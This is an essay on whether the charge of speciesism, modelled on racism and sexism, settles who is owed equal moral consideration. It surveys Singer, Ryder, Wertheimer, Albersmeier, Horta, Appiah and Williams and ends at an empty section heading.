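# Whether charges of prejudice or speciesism can settle who is owed equal moral treatment

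## The charge of speciesism and the question of who is owed equal treatment

Speciesism means giving a being's interests more weight than the equal interests of others because that being is human. The word dates from 1970, and philosophers have argued ever since over whether it names a prejudice like racism and sexism or a defensible way of ranking moral claims. Their argument bears on the treatment of animals and also on a question that any belief in equality raises. If all human beings have an equal claim to moral concern, why should the claim stop with them, and if it extends further, how far?

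Suppose a woman and a pig are each about to suffer pain that is equally strong and equally long, with no after-effects. A bystander can prevent only one of the two pains. He spares the woman, and when someone asks him why, he answers that she is human, which is his whole reason. He does not claim that she would have suffered more, or that he had promised to look after her.

Whether he did wrong depends on some standard of equal treatment, and we can ask of any such standard what it requires, whom it covers, and how much those outside it count. It might require the bystander to toss a coin between two equal pains, or only forbid him to ignore either. The beings a standard covers are its domain, and if the pig is outside the domain, the bystander broke no rule of equality by choosing the woman. The pig could be outside and still matter morally for its own sake, which is what philosophers mean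 by moral status. Hurting it for fun would then be wrong, even though its pain counted for less than hers.

People easily move from one of these to another, usually by taking "animals matter" to mean "animals matter equally". Albersmeier (2021), in *Speciesism and Speciescentrism*, distinguishes them with two older terms. A being's considerability is whether it is taken into account at all, and its significance is how much its interests weigh against those of others. She thinks the most common outlook uses a different test for each, so that any being that can feel gets some consideration and humans get the most. The bystander could hold this view without contradicting himself, and he would presumably have spared the pig if the woman had not been there.

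### Interests and equal consideration

An interest is something that would make a being's life go better or worse for it. The woman and the pig both have an interest in avoiding the pain. Two interests are equal when satisfying them would benefit their holders to the same extent, so interests of quite different kinds can be equal. Equal consideration means giving equal interests the same weight.

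Giving interests equal weight need not mean giving their holders the same treatment. In *What Is Speciesism?*, Horta (2010) imagines two patients in equally grave danger, one with a diseased liver and the other with a diseased heart. A doctor who weighs their interests equally will treat both, but with different drugs. Horta offers the example in reply to the philosopher Mary Midgley, who held that species differs from race because nobody can know how to treat an animal without knowing its species. Animals differ, she argued, in the warmth, space and company they need. Horta answers that Midgley has described what animals' interests are, which is separate from how much they count. This seems a good answer, since a zookeeper who heats one enclosure and floods another may be giving the needs of both occupants equal weight.

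Equal consideration also allows unequal interests to be given unequal weight. Peter Singer, the philosopher who did most to spread the charge of speciesism, never asked for dogs to have the vote, as Hopster notes in *Science and Speciesism* (2022). Singer also accepts that how much a being loses by dying can depend partly on how aware it was of its own existence over time. Jeff McMahan, another philosopher Hopster quotes, extends this idea to suffering, which he thinks usually does more psychological damage in a human life because the life it damages matters more.

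Real choices between a woman and a pig are seldom as simple as the bystander's. The woman might dread the pain for days beforehand or remember it for years, and how much humans and pigs differ in these ways is partly a question for research on animal minds. The case is designed to exclude such differences. If the bystander had answered that the woman would suffer more, Singer would not have objected to that kind of reason. Once the pains are equal, only a preference for the human as such remains, and the charge of speciesism is directed at that preference.

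### Ryder's word and Singer's argument

Richard Ryder, a clinical psychologist at the Warneford Hospital in Oxford, thought of the word "speciesism" in his bath in 1970. By Hopster's account, Ryder felt that the liberation movements of the 1960s had overlooked animals. He wrote a leaflet of about 400 words and circulated it around Oxford, then used the word again in a 1971 academic essay, where he predicted that enlightened minds might one day abhor speciesism as they now detested racism. Singer, then a graduate student in Oxford, contacted him a few months after the leaflet and later invited him to co-write a book. Ryder declined, and Singer published *Animal Liberation* alone in 1975, crediting Ryder with the term.

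In that book Singer defined speciesism as "a prejudice or attitude of bias" that favours the interests of one's own species over those of others. He chose the name "by analogy with racism", and in the chapter *All Animals Are Equal* he held that the same principle condemns both. He asked how greater intelligence can entitle humans to use animals if it does not entitle one human to use another for his own ends.

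Set out in steps, the argument that grew from this runs as follows.

1. To favour humans over other beings with equal interests is to discriminate by species.
2. Discriminating by species is relevantly like discriminating by race or sex.
3. Racism and sexism are prejudices, so favouring humans is a prejudice too.
4. Acting on a prejudice is wrong.
5. Therefore equal consideration extends to every being that has interests, whatever its species.

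Singer holds that only sentient beings, those capable of experiences that feel good or bad, have interests. In a brief summary of his position, he moves from the claim that speciesism is an ethically indefensible form of discrimination to the claim that all sentient beings have interests deserving equal consideration. *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement* describes this reasoning as a widespread argument against speciesism but defends the opposite conclusion, that a person can endorse speciesism without being prejudiced.

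Prejudice plays little part in a second reading of Singer. According to Jaquet (2025) in *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really*, Singer holds that racism is wrong because it breaches the principle of equal consideration, and concludes that speciesism is wrong because it breaches the same principle. A prejudice is a fault in someone's attitudes or beliefs, whereas a breach of the principle is a mistake about how much an interest weighs, so the bystander might be guilty of one without the other. On this reading, Singer's argument depends on how he can defend the principle for beings outside the human species.

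The numbered version has a further difficulty at the fifth step. Suppose the first four steps are sound, and the bystander concedes that the woman's being human did not justify sparing her. He may still say that he spared her because she can reason and make plans. In a 1990 passage that Albersmeier quotes, Singer himself called this appeal to capacities a "very different position" from speciesism. It may be a bad position, and many humans cannot reason or plan. But showing that species is no ground for extra weight does not show that having interests is the only ground for moral weight. The argument needs another premise to extend equal treatment to every being with interests, and accusing humans who favour humans of prejudice does not obviously supply it.

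### What the word picks out

The first step looks like the safest of the five, but it is less clear than it looks, because "favouring humans" covers several different things. Roger Wertheimer presses the point in *Understanding Speciesism*, a polemic against the whole charge. He finds five characterisations of speciesism in a single article by Singer in the *New York Review*, all within fourteen paragraphs, and complains that Singer never remarks on the differences between them. In paraphrase they are:

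- ignoring or discounting the interests of animals simply because the animals are not of our species;
- making species both necessary and sufficient for membership of the moral community;
- holding that species matters morally in itself;
- holding that people may justifiably prefer a being simply because it belongs to *Homo sapiens*;
- holding that people have a special obligation to put members of their own species ahead of others.

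A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. The bystander accepts the fourth but rejects the fifth if he believes that he was permitted to spare the woman but would not blame someone who spared the pig. Accepting only the third does not commit a person to a view about which species matters more, or whether any does. Wertheimer adds that each of the five is consistent with any policy towards animals, from complete disregard to radical protection. Even someone who excludes animals from the moral community altogether can think that they deserve the care a good owner gives a pet.

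Wertheimer's own definition is narrower. For him, speciesism, "perspicuously specified", is the belief that being human is reason enough for full moral membership. This leaves open whether anything else is enough too, so someone could believe it and still toss a coin between the woman and the pig.

Wertheimer is even more critical of Ryder's definition of speciesism as hurting others because they belong to another species. He objects that people who eat beef hurt cows because they like the taste, and that the cow's not being human merely removes a restraint that would otherwise have stopped them. He is right about their motive, but his objection does little to defend the bystander, who gives the woman's species as his reason for sparing her.

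The list of five may not do much damage by itself, because Wertheimer quotes single clauses, and a writer attacking a family of views may reasonably describe several of them in one article. But Singer's more formal definitions also shift. In 1975 he defined speciesism as a prejudice; in 1990, as Albersmeier records, he defined it as the "view" that species membership is in itself a reason for giving one being's interests more weight. A view can be mistaken without being a prejudice, so the later definition drops the claim of prejudice that the third step was meant to establish.

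A related dispute is whether people who favour humans for some further reason, such as intelligence, count as speciesists. Singer's 1990 formula excludes them, but Horta would include them. He compares them to a member of the Ku Klux Klan who says that he has nothing against other races as such and that he looks down on them only because their culture is less developed. Everyone would still call him a racist. Horta concludes that "speciesism" should likewise cover unjustified disadvantage to other species, whatever reason people give for it.

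Albersmeier agrees about how broad the word is but sees a gap in the reasoning. Suppose that humans were the only primates with opposable thumbs, and that somebody made such thumbs a condition of counting morally at all. His theory would be absurd, but it doesn't mention species, so it is unclear what would make it speciesist. She answers that the label fits if a prior commitment to favouring humans, conscious or not, explains why he picked thumbs. An honest mistake without such a commitment would not be speciesism. This restriction is sensible, but it means that anyone who calls such a theory speciesist must show something about where it came from, as well as what is wrong with it.

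### A verdict or a description

The sharpest disagreement is over whether "speciesism" should mean something wrong by definition. Horta thinks it should. He considers speciesism a kind of discrimination, which he defines as treating or considering someone worse than others without justification. The definition he and Albersmeier published in 2020, which she adopts in her 2021 paper, reads in part "the unjustified comparatively worse consideration or treatment" of those who are not classified as members of a favoured species, or who are classified as members of a disregarded one.

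The word "comparatively" matters because, on this account, a person can discriminate without doing any harm. In a later article, Horta gives the example of a vegan who never hurts an animal but donates only to human causes, on the principle that we should always help our own species first.

The word "unjustified" matters more. Horta accepts that giving human interests priority would not be speciesist if it turned out to be justified, just as it is not sexist to offer gynaecological care only to women. So we can't tell whether the bystander is a speciesist until we have settled whether his reason is a good one. *How to test whether an attitude is speciesist*, by Animal Ethics, treats speciesism as unjust and then has to ask separately whether a given attitude is unjust. Its whole argument on that question depends on a test of whether people would approve of the attitude under conditions of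 impartiality. Wertheimer compares definitions of this sort to defining theft as wrongful taking, which leaves judges and legislators to work out which takings are wrongful.

Other philosophers use the word "speciesism" neutrally. Shelly Kagan meant it as an open question when he asked, in the title of a 2016 paper, what is wrong with speciesism. Jaquet uses the word the same way in *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, though he sides with the critics of speciesism. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Speciesism* (2014) gives the usual reason, which is that defining speciesism as wrong would rule out in advance that it could be justified. In the neutral sense, the bystander is a speciesist by his own account, but that doesn't settle whether he did anything wrong.

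Albersmeier argues against treating "speciesism" as a neutral term. Ryder and Singer introduced the word in order to condemn, so a philosopher who asks whether speciesism is justified has changed the subject, which might be harmless if everyone knew about the change. Her main argument is that most speakers would lose a word they need. Only people who think that no treatment could wrong an animal can give up the condemning word without loss, because they have no wrong to name. Everybody else, including those who rank humans well above pigs, regards some human practices as abuse and has a use for a word that condemns them. Some philosophers happily describe themselves as speciesists, as Carl Cohen did in 1986 when he defended experiments on animals, but Albersmeier doesn't think this makes the word neutral. Some people describe themselves as racists, and nobody infers that "racism" ought to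 become a neutral term. People argue instead about whether particular policies are racist, and she sees no reason why arguments about animals should not take the same form.

Albersmeier's comparison with racism is weakest where she needs it most, and she comes close to saying so when she grants that philosophers still debate preferring humans more than they debate preferring one race. She therefore proposes a second word, "speciescentrism", for any position that assigns moral relevance to an individual's species, and asks writers not to condemn a preference as speciesist while its justification is still under serious discussion. Her disagreement with Jaquet is smaller than it first appears, since both see the need for a neutral term and differ only over which word to use. Roger Fjellstrom's *Specifying Speciesism* (2002) had already set out conditions for a concept that both sides of the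 controversy could accept.

Horta and Jaquet also assume that a good definition of speciesism must match a good definition of racism. Jaquet uses this assumption against Travis Timmerman, who defines speciesists as people who believe that humans have a higher moral status. Jaquet imagines Buck, a white man who treats black people worse out of disrespect but has never thought about anyone's moral status. Buck is plainly a racist, so a definition of racism as a belief about status is too narrow, and the parallel definition of speciesism must be too. This is persuasive to someone who already accepts the parallel, but a person who doubts the second step of the numbered argument has less reason to model the definition of speciesism on racism, and Albersmeier concedes this about similar reasoning from the analogy.

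Which step of the argument needs defending depends on how "discriminate" and "speciesism" are defined. If the words already mean something unjustified, then the first step asserts that favouring humans is unjustified, and a defender of the bystander will reject it. Insisting on it anyway would be begging the question, because the premise already contains the disputed conclusion. If the words are neutral, the bystander can grant the first step, since he has said that he chose by species. His critic must then explain why choosing by species resembles choosing by race, and show that the resemblance is close enough to make his choice a prejudice.

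## How far favouring humans resembles racism and sexism

Ryder and Singer both liken favouring humans to racism, but they point to different similarities. Ryder points to people's motives. In *Understanding Speciesism*, Wertheimer quotes his definition of speciesism as "hurting others because they are members of another species". Replacing "species" with "race" gives a fair description of a racist attack.

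Singer argues that speciesism resembles racism and sexism in how people weigh interests. In the central passage from *Animal Liberation*, quoted in *Racism, Speciesism, and the Argument from Analogy* (Cantens, 2024), Singer writes that racists violate a principle of equality by giving greater weight to the interests of their own race when these clash with the interests of another. Sexists do the same for their own sex, and speciesists similarly let the interests of their own species "override the greater interests of members of other species". On this account, a person can violate the principle without hatred or false beliefs. A man who wished both races well and had all his facts right would still violate it if he gave more weight to a white person's pain.

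The word "greater" in the clause about species makes the speciesist's conduct sound worse than the racist's. The racist gives extra weight to his own side, while the speciesist lets a smaller interest defeat a larger one. The bystander who spared the woman instead of the pig didn't do that, because the two pains were equal. If the pig's pain would have been ten times worse and he had still spared the woman, Singer's sentence would fit him, and some people who would excuse the original choice would hesitate over this one. Singer's principle forbids extra weight in both cases, but a reader could accept the comparison with racism for factory farms, where a pleasant meal is put before an animal's whole life, and still resist it for the bystander.

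### Analogy and consistency

The comparison can support two different arguments. In an argument from analogy, some feature makes racism wrong, favouring humans has the same feature, and so favouring humans is wrong too. The other argument is a demand for consistency, on which anyone who already rejects racism must also reject speciesism. The philosopher Cora Diamond thinks that people undervalue animals but dislikes this way of defending them. In a line Cantens quotes, she parodied the demand as telling people who are "knee-jerk liberals" about race and sex to "go knee-jerk about cows and guinea-pigs" too.

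The argument from analogy needs a correct account of what makes racism wrong. Finding a feature that racism and speciesism share isn't enough, since they share many, including some that are harmless. Cantens makes this point about comparisons between factory farms and the Holocaust. Someone who draws the comparison will say that both involve suffering on a huge scale. A critic can answer that the Holocaust was evil partly because its perpetrators intended to destroy a people, and nobody intends to destroy chickens. The first person can reply that most Germans were merely indifferent, much as most people are to chickens now. The two sides disagree about which feature matters, and they can't settle that by pointing to the similarity alone.

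A demand for consistency can rest on whichever account of racism the listener accepts, even if that account is false, so its force varies from one listener to the next. Someone who opposes racism because it gives unequal weight to equal interests will find it hard to explain why a pig's interests are an exception. Someone who opposes it because racists hold false beliefs about other people's abilities can reply that his beliefs about pigs are true. Someone who opposes it because its victims are human beings can favour humans over pigs without contradicting herself.

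Even a listener whose beliefs do conflict can choose which to give up. He is unlikely to abandon his opposition to racism, but he may decide that he stated his reason for it too broadly. If he used to say that all equal interests deserve equal weight, he can now say that all equal human interests do. Singer will call this revision arbitrary. Singer may be right, but he then needs an argument about species, because the narrower principle rules out racism just as firmly as the wider one.

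### Extrinsic and intrinsic racism

In a 1990 essay, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah distinguished two forms of racism that call for different answers. The philosophy course notes *Extrinsic, Intrinsic & Cultural Racisms* (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2014) give his definitions. Extrinsic racists make moral distinctions between races because they believe that the races differ in qualities such as honesty, courage or intelligence, which people generally accept as grounds for treating individuals differently. Intrinsic racists think that each race has a different moral status whatever its members are like, and that sharing a race with someone is in itself a reason to prefer that person.

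Extrinsic and intrinsic racists should respond differently to evidence. If an extrinsic racist learns that the people he despises are as honest and clever as his own, he loses his reason for despising them. He may refuse to look at the evidence, and Appiah thinks such refusals are typical of real racists, but the evidence is relevant to what he claims. An intrinsic racist can accept all the same evidence without changing his attitude.

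The same distinction applies to people who favour humans. A farmer who says that pigs count for less because they cannot reason or make plans holds an extrinsic view, and research on pigs' minds could show that he is wrong. The bystander holds an intrinsic view, which no discovery about pigs can refute, because he would have given the same answer even if the pig had been as clever as the woman.

The farmer is also harder to refute than an extrinsic racist. Opponents could attack the racist's beliefs about ability because they were false, but many of the beliefs that people cite in favour of humans are true. No pig has written a book or drawn up a contract, and Bernard Williams points in *The Human Prejudice* to a "sharp and spectacular behavioural gap" between humans and even their nearest primate relatives. Critics can correct the farmer where he underestimates pigs, but they then have to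 argue that the remaining differences don't affect how much a pain counts, which is a moral claim and not a finding about animals.

Intrinsic racism need not rest on a mistake about ability. On Appiah's account, as MIT OpenCourseWare presents it, intrinsic racists misunderstand public morality, because they carry a preference over into matters where morality does not allow it. In private life we may form attachments that rest on arbitrary likes and dislikes, so there is nothing wrong with giving a birthday present to your mother and none to your professor. But you must keep your promises to both of them.

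Some ways of favouring humans might count as private attachments. According to Wertheimer, David DeGrazia, himself a critic of speciesism, accepts that one person can give to a Jewish charity and another to a black civil-rights organisation without either being racist. He also accepts that someone can devote himself to human welfare and never donate to animals without being speciesist in any sense that condemns him. Horta's vegan, who gives only to human causes, is a harder case, since she has made it a rule for everybody to put our own species first. The bystander is harder still to excuse this way, because he was choosing between two strangers in pain, which looks much more like keeping a promise than like buying a present.

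However, Appiah assumes that race is no moral basis for distinguishing between people. The course notes raise the question of whether he has an argument for this, and the support they find is his remark that denying it goes against the mainstream of Western moral philosophy. That may be enough for race, since hardly anyone now needs persuading. But appealing to that mainstream would not help against the bystander, because few philosophers in it gave an animal's pain the same weight as a human's.

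Intrinsic racists commonly make one factual mistake, which is to believe in what Appiah calls racialism, the view that each race has its own inherited essence that accounts for more than skin colour and hair. Appiah thinks this view is false but morally neutral in itself, and according to Oxford University Press's summary of his essay, it underlies both forms of racism. The bystander makes no such mistake in thinking that the woman is human and the pig is not, but this does little to defend him. Even if racialism had turned out to be true, a preference for one race as such would still strike most of us as wrong, so its falsehood can't be the main thing wrong with intrinsic racism.

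### Whether people give the reason openly

Williams thinks that the preference for humans differs in structure from racism and sexism. He observes that few racists ever treated "he's black" as a reason on its own. Some discriminated without giving reasons, because they lived among people who agreed with them. When racists and sexists had to justify themselves to their victims or to outsiders, they claimed that black people or women were intellectually or morally weak, which at least looked relevant to jobs or the vote. These claims were false, and people believed them because they kept the system going.

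"It's a human being" is used differently as a reason. People appeal to it openly when they proclaim human rights, and they feel no need to add anything to it. Williams says that if we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we send all the help we can for that reason alone, without first asking whether they have language or culture. He also doubts that such facts could justify the preference for humans. He finds it hard to see how having literature and technology explains why humans may eat other animals but not each other, unless we think it simply better that literature and technology should flourish. And he thinks our high opinion of them is one more expression of the preference we were trying to justify.

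Julian Savulescu, an Oxford bioethicist, objects that the difference in structure is a historical accident, an argument that Grau (2016) quotes and answers in *A Sensible Speciesism?*. Savulescu argues that racists could have cited race as a bare fact, just as people now cite humanity. People who favour humans could have gone on doing so without thinking about justification, or offered bad rationalisations, such as that only humans have souls. If either attitude could have taken either form, he thinks, the form can't make one of them respectable.

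Grau replies that Savulescu has mistaken the kind of claim Williams was making. Williams was describing how these attitudes have in fact worked, and had little interest in what must be true in every possible world. He also conceded that the difference in structure doesn't show that favouring humans is not a prejudice. According to Grau, the difference suggests that concern for human beings is deep. Attempts to justify it tend to fail because it is at least as basic for many of us as the values we would use to justify it. It is still deep even though we might have been different, since "a contingent fact about us can still be a deep fact about us".

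Grau seems right about what Williams meant, but Savulescu's point still holds. Appiah's intrinsic racist already does what Savulescu imagines, and his candour doesn't make him any better. Deep attitudes can also be bad. The difference does affect how a critic should proceed. Much of the case against racism consisted in refuting rationalisations and showing whose interests they served. If the preference for humans doesn't rest on rationalisations, refuting them won't weaken it, and the critic has to show instead that the preference needs a further reason, which Williams denies.

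He thinks a more decisive difference is that oppressed people eventually speak for themselves, whereas animals never will, so human beings will always have to act as their trustees. The only question about animals is therefore how we should treat them. A white man who thought this was the only question about black people or women would already be prejudiced, because he would be leaving them out of a discussion in which they could answer him.

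Refusing to justify yourself to someone who can ask for a justification is a real wrong, and nobody can do it to a pig. Singer's complaint, though, is about how trustees weigh the interests in their care. A nurse who gave black newborns less pain relief because they were black would be a racist, although none of them could have asked her for a justification. Likewise, a bystander choosing between a human and a pig may be the only one of the three who can discuss what he should do, and he may still give the pig's pain too little weight.

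### Whether we need to know the species

Midgley's point that we cannot treat an animal well without knowing its species looks like another difference between species and race. Horta replied that this concerns how we should treat an animal, not how much its interests count. Medical practice also supports his reply. Chappell, in *What animal rights advocates get wrong*, points out that doctors offer mammograms to women and prostate checks to men, and that they sometimes treat patients of different races differently because some diseases are more common in some races. So we sometimes need to know someone's race or sex to treat them well, but nobody concludes from this that the pain of one race counts for more.

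Chappell draws a different conclusion from these examples. She believes that animals have rights but thinks that "it is wrong to discriminate on the grounds of species" is a poor argument for them. If "discriminate" means treating others differently in a morally wrong way, the principle is trivially true. If it means only treating them differently, the principle is false, and so are the parallel principles about race and sex, as the example of the doctors shows. But "discriminate" can also mean giving less weight to equal interests because of race, sex or species. On that reading the principle is not trivially true, and mammograms are not a counterexample to it.

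Wertheimer makes a version of Midgley's point that is harder to answer. He argues that we know roughly how to treat people so that their race is irrelevant, but that we cannot be blind to sex in the same way, at least in private life, and that the idea of being blind to species "has got to be a joke". A principle of equal consideration is definite only to the extent that we can make decisions without considering the feature that is supposed not to matter. If a clerk deletes every mention of race from a file, a judge can still reach a fair decision in most cases. If the clerk deletes every mention of species, she can't tell whether six months alone in a dark shed was torture or a comfortable hibernation. She needs to know the species to find out what the interests are, and then she needs a common scale on which to compare them, which Wertheimer denies exists.

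This goes further than Midgley did, because it concerns whether two interests are equal at all. It would make many accusations of speciesism difficult to prove. But comparing one person's pain with another's is also difficult, and nobody thinks this justifies discounting the pain of foreigners. Nor does the difficulty excuse the bystander, because the example stipulates that the two pains are equal, and he chose the woman because she was human, not because he was unsure how much pigs feel.

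### The appeal to common humanity

A more serious problem for the analogy is that the campaign against racism may have relied on an appeal to shared humanity, which critics of speciesism want to discard. Wertheimer claims that campaigners who extended equality to more people hardly ever questioned whether biological relations matter, and did not insist that the oppressed were sentient or self-conscious. He says people were moved by "a steady drumming that these oppressed individuals are fellow human beings".

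Kieran Setiya argues in *Humanism* (2019) that being human is ethically relevant, and that some of our reasons for caring about humans do not extend to other animals. His view does not make people's equal worth depend on their abilities, so it includes people born with severe cognitive disabilities. On this view, a person can consistently reject racism and favour humans for the same reason.

The appeal to common humanity may have mattered less than Wertheimer thinks, and some of the evidence against him comes from his own notes. He writes there that opponents of racism and sexism also had to rebut claims that black people and women lacked intelligence, conscience or self-control, and he accepts that such claims, if left unrebutted, would have justified treating them differently. He takes the claims as indirect evidence for his view, since they imply that the victims would have been equals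 without the supposed defect. But they could equally be evidence against it. If everyone had agreed that being human was enough for equal standing, a supposed lack of intelligence should not have deprived anyone of it. Wertheimer can reply that equals may need different treatment, as children do, but slave owners claimed far more authority over slaves than a guardian has over a child.

Sexism fits Wertheimer's account even less well. He concedes that the language of common humanity was less prominent in the campaign against sexism, because sexists often agreed that women were human and inferred that men had a duty to rule over the "weaker" sex. Agreeing that women were human therefore did not settle the dispute.

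In a related debate, many writers have held that we treat others inhumanely when we fail to see them as human. Critics reply that people who commit atrocities often see their victims as human and are cruel to them partly for that reason. If the critics are right, reminding people of a common humanity may be less effective than Wertheimer supposes. Aleksy Tarasenko-Struc, in *Humanism: A Reconsideration*, defends the older view and argues that the two most common objections to it are unpersuasive.

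What persuaded people that racism was wrong may not be what makes it wrong. "They are human too" might have worked as shorthand for "they suffer and love their children as you do", and much of that is true of pigs. So the history can't show that Singer's account of racism is wrong, but it does show that someone can oppose racism wholeheartedly without accepting his account. That is enough to defeat his demand for consistency when he addresses it to everybody.

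### Character and cost

Wertheimer also doubts that critics of speciesism really believe it is like racism. He and his friends would not stay close to an unrepentant racist, whereas people who call meat-eaters speciesists stay friends with them. But how severely we judge people depends partly on how common their conduct is. In a society where nearly everyone owned slaves, an opponent of slavery who shunned slave owners would have had few neighbours to talk to, so her staying on good terms with them would have been poor evidence about whether slavery was wrong.

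Wertheimer's other argument is that racism served the people who practised it, while the belief that every human counts requires healthy adults to make enormous sacrifices for people whose mental capacities are undeveloped, damaged or gone. A group looking only to its own advantage would have been foolish to adopt that belief. He contrasts this with the Nazis, who killed disabled people of their own supposed race. The argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks that favouring humans is mere selfishness, but a weak reply to Singer, because a racist society that looked after its own disabled members would still be racist in its treatment of everybody else.

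### Why the comparison offends

In 2003 the campaign group People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) toured an exhibition called *The Holocaust on Your Plate*. One panel showed an emaciated prisoner beside a cow with protruding ribs. Matt Prescott, who devised the exhibition and had lost relatives in the Holocaust, said that the same mindset lay behind the Holocaust and the treatment of animals: that we may do as we like to those we decide are different or inferior. Public condemnation was fierce, and PETA withdrew the exhibition in 2005. That year it launched another, in which it asked whether animals were the new slaves and placed photographs of captive animals next to images of the slave trade. Scot X. Esdaile, a former president of a local branch of the NAACP, the black civil-rights organisation, responded, "You have used us enough."

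Activists replied that the comparison insults people only if animals are inferior, and that this is the point in dispute. Marjorie Spiegel, in a book comparing human and animal slavery, wrote that the comparison was "offensive only to the speciesist". Ingrid Newkirk, a founder of PETA, apologised for the pain the Holocaust exhibition had caused but not for the analogy, and regretted that people had been unable to see past the horror to the argument.

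Cantens, who is sympathetic to animal liberation, thinks this answer misses what the critics object to. PETA meant its paired photographs to raise the cow to the level of the prisoner, but a viewer may instead see the prisoner lowered to the level of the cow. For black and Jewish viewers, this second reading has a history. Europeans justified conquest and slavery by classing other peoples as less than human, and the writer Syl Ko argues that racism still depends on marking people as animals. People whose own standing as human beings is insecure have reason to fear the comparison, regardless of their views on animals.

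She may also think it leaves out much of what was done to her people. Cantens quotes James Baldwin's recollection that as a child he despised himself, and therefore his parents and brothers, because he had absorbed others' view of him. Ko points out that animals can't suffer in this way, since nobody can make a pig feel less than human. Singer's principle explains why it is wrong to discount a black child's pain, but on Cantens's account it doesn't explain the further wrong of teaching the child that he is an animal.

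The activists can reply that their principle does condemn racial ranking, because it condemns every ranking based on an irrelevant difference. Cantens grants this as far as it goes, but denies that the evil of dehumanising people is just another case of arbitrary discrimination. This objection works against the argument from analogy if the argument is meant to explain everything that is wrong with racism. It does not refute a more modest version, in which racism might involve several wrongs and share one of them, the unequal weighing of interests, with the treatment of pigs. The critics Cantens describes need not deny this, because they are not trying to show that an animal's pain matters less.

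Cantens would like activists to trace causal links between the two wrongs instead of drawing parallels. The historian Karl Jacoby has argued that early farming societies modelled human slavery on the domestication of animals and used the same whips, chains and brands. In Sumer the word for a castrated slave boy was also the word for a young castrated donkey or ox. If people learned to enslave each other by first mastering animals, opponents of racism have a reason to care about animals that doesn't depend on the two wrongs being alike. Unlike Singer's reason, this one would no longer apply if the link between the two practices were broken, and it doesn't settle how the bystander should weigh the pig's pain.

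### If every disanalogy fails

Suppose that, despite these differences, "she is human" is no better a reason for giving the woman extra weight than "she is white". The bystander would then have to find another reason for sparing her or admit that he had none, and so would anyone else who relies on species alone.

He could still appeal to the woman's capacities, and the comparison with racism doesn't settle whether that reply works, since caring about such capacities was not what made racists wrong. When people accept that race doesn't justify unequal treatment, they learn that one boundary is in the wrong place, but not where the right one is. The same would be true if they accepted that species doesn't justify it.

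The comparison would also leave open what kind of fault the bystander has committed. Real racists typically ignore evidence or bear ill will towards the people they mistreat, but the bystander has his facts right and wishes the pig no harm. If the analogy holds, he resembles the racist in giving extra weight to some interests without a good enough reason. A further argument is needed to show that everyone who does this is prejudiced, a claim Kagan denies.

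## When favouring one group is a prejudice

Even if the bystander discriminated against the pig, it doesn't follow that he was prejudiced against it. Suppose a restaurant owner in a segregated town refuses to hire black waiters because his white customers would stop coming. He thinks no worse of black people than of anyone else, and he would hire them if his customers changed their minds. He discriminates, and most of us would say he does wrong, but the prejudice is his customers'. Prejudice can also exist without discrimination, as in a hermit who despises foreigners but never meets one.

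When Ryder introduced the word "speciesism", he called it discrimination in one sentence and a form of prejudice in the next, without saying how the two are related, as Albersmeier points out in *Ambivalent Speciesism* (2024). Later writers disagree about the relation. Some legal philosophers hold that unequal treatment counts as discrimination when it stems from prejudice, while psychologists often treat discrimination as the part of prejudice that shows in behaviour. Albersmeier, drawing on the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, also considers whether discrimination can lead to prejudice. People may consider the evidence about one group less carefully than they should, which might already be a kind of discrimination, and become prejudiced as a result.

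She doubts that this last idea works, because discrimination is comparative and prejudice is not. To discriminate is to treat or consider some worse than others, so a man who shouts at women does not discriminate against them if he shouts at men just as much. A prejudiced person judges people less well than he could, so a man who suspects everybody he meets of wanting to cheat him may well be prejudiced against everybody.

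### Evidence, ill will and disrespect

Many accounts of prejudice place the fault in how a person handles evidence. In an influential 1954 book, the psychologist Gordon Allport described prejudice as "thinking ill of others without warrant". The philosopher Miranda Fricker describes it as a judgement formed or kept without proper regard to the evidence, and adds that an emotional investment typically makes the person resist counter-evidence. An example from the Prindle Institute (2022) fits both descriptions. White scientists in the nineteenth century widely agreed that African-Americans were impervious to pain. Someone who used this belief to excuse cruelty might have been right that pain matters morally and still have been prejudiced in his belief about who felt it.

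On Fricker's account, a prejudice can also be flattering. Albersmeier's examples include the belief that women have a superior moral sensibility and the belief that dogs are loyal. The belief about dogs may lead an owner to punish a frightened dog for biting, as though it had betrayed him. People who hold such flattering beliefs can still neglect what the individual in front of them needs.

Endre Begby, another philosopher Albersmeier discusses, denies that prejudiced people must be handling evidence badly. Someone who believes that women are worse than men at abstract reasoning almost always thinks this is true of most women, not all. He expects to meet exceptions, so when he meets a brilliant woman mathematician he can keep his belief without ignoring any evidence. If everyone he had reason to trust told him the same thing, he may have reasoned about as well as a person with his information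 could. Fricker allows for such people but treats them as unlucky exceptions, while Begby thinks they are the normal case. If he is right, we can't define prejudice by bad reasoning, although many prejudices may still begin with it.

On another account, prejudice is ill will. This explains why a landlord who loathes Catholics seems prejudiced even if everything he believes about his Catholic tenants is true. But it does not count a man as prejudiced if he adores women but would never let one run his company. It also implies that nearly everyone who favours humans is free of prejudice, since, as Wertheimer remarks in *The Relevance of Speciesism to Life Sciences Practices*, meat-eaters "generally have nothing against other animals". Singer is unlikely to accept that result, because the practices he attacks do not depend on hatred of animals.

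A third possibility is that prejudice is a form of disrespect. Philosophers of discrimination have developed this idea most fully, though mainly to explain why discrimination is wrong, not to define prejudice. Benjamin Eidelson, in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), argues that discrimination is wrong in itself when it shows a failure to respect people as persons, for instance by giving their interests less weight than an equal's interests deserve. Deborah Hellman, in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), argues that it is wrong when it demeans people, which depends on what the act expresses in its social setting, regardless of what the agent intended. Lippert-Rasmussen disagrees with both and, in *Born Free and Equal?* (2014), explains the wrong by the harm discrimination does, so it can be wrong without any bad attitude behind it.

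Explaining prejudice as disrespect has an advantage over explaining it as ill will, because it covers the condescending employer as well as the hate-filled landlord. But it is harder to apply to animals. Eidelson and Hellman write about people, whose equal standing they can take for granted. If disrespect means giving someone's interests less weight than they are due, we have to know how much weight the pig's pain is due before we can say that the bystander disrespected the pig.

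### Horoscopes, Tuesdays and a misplaced boundary

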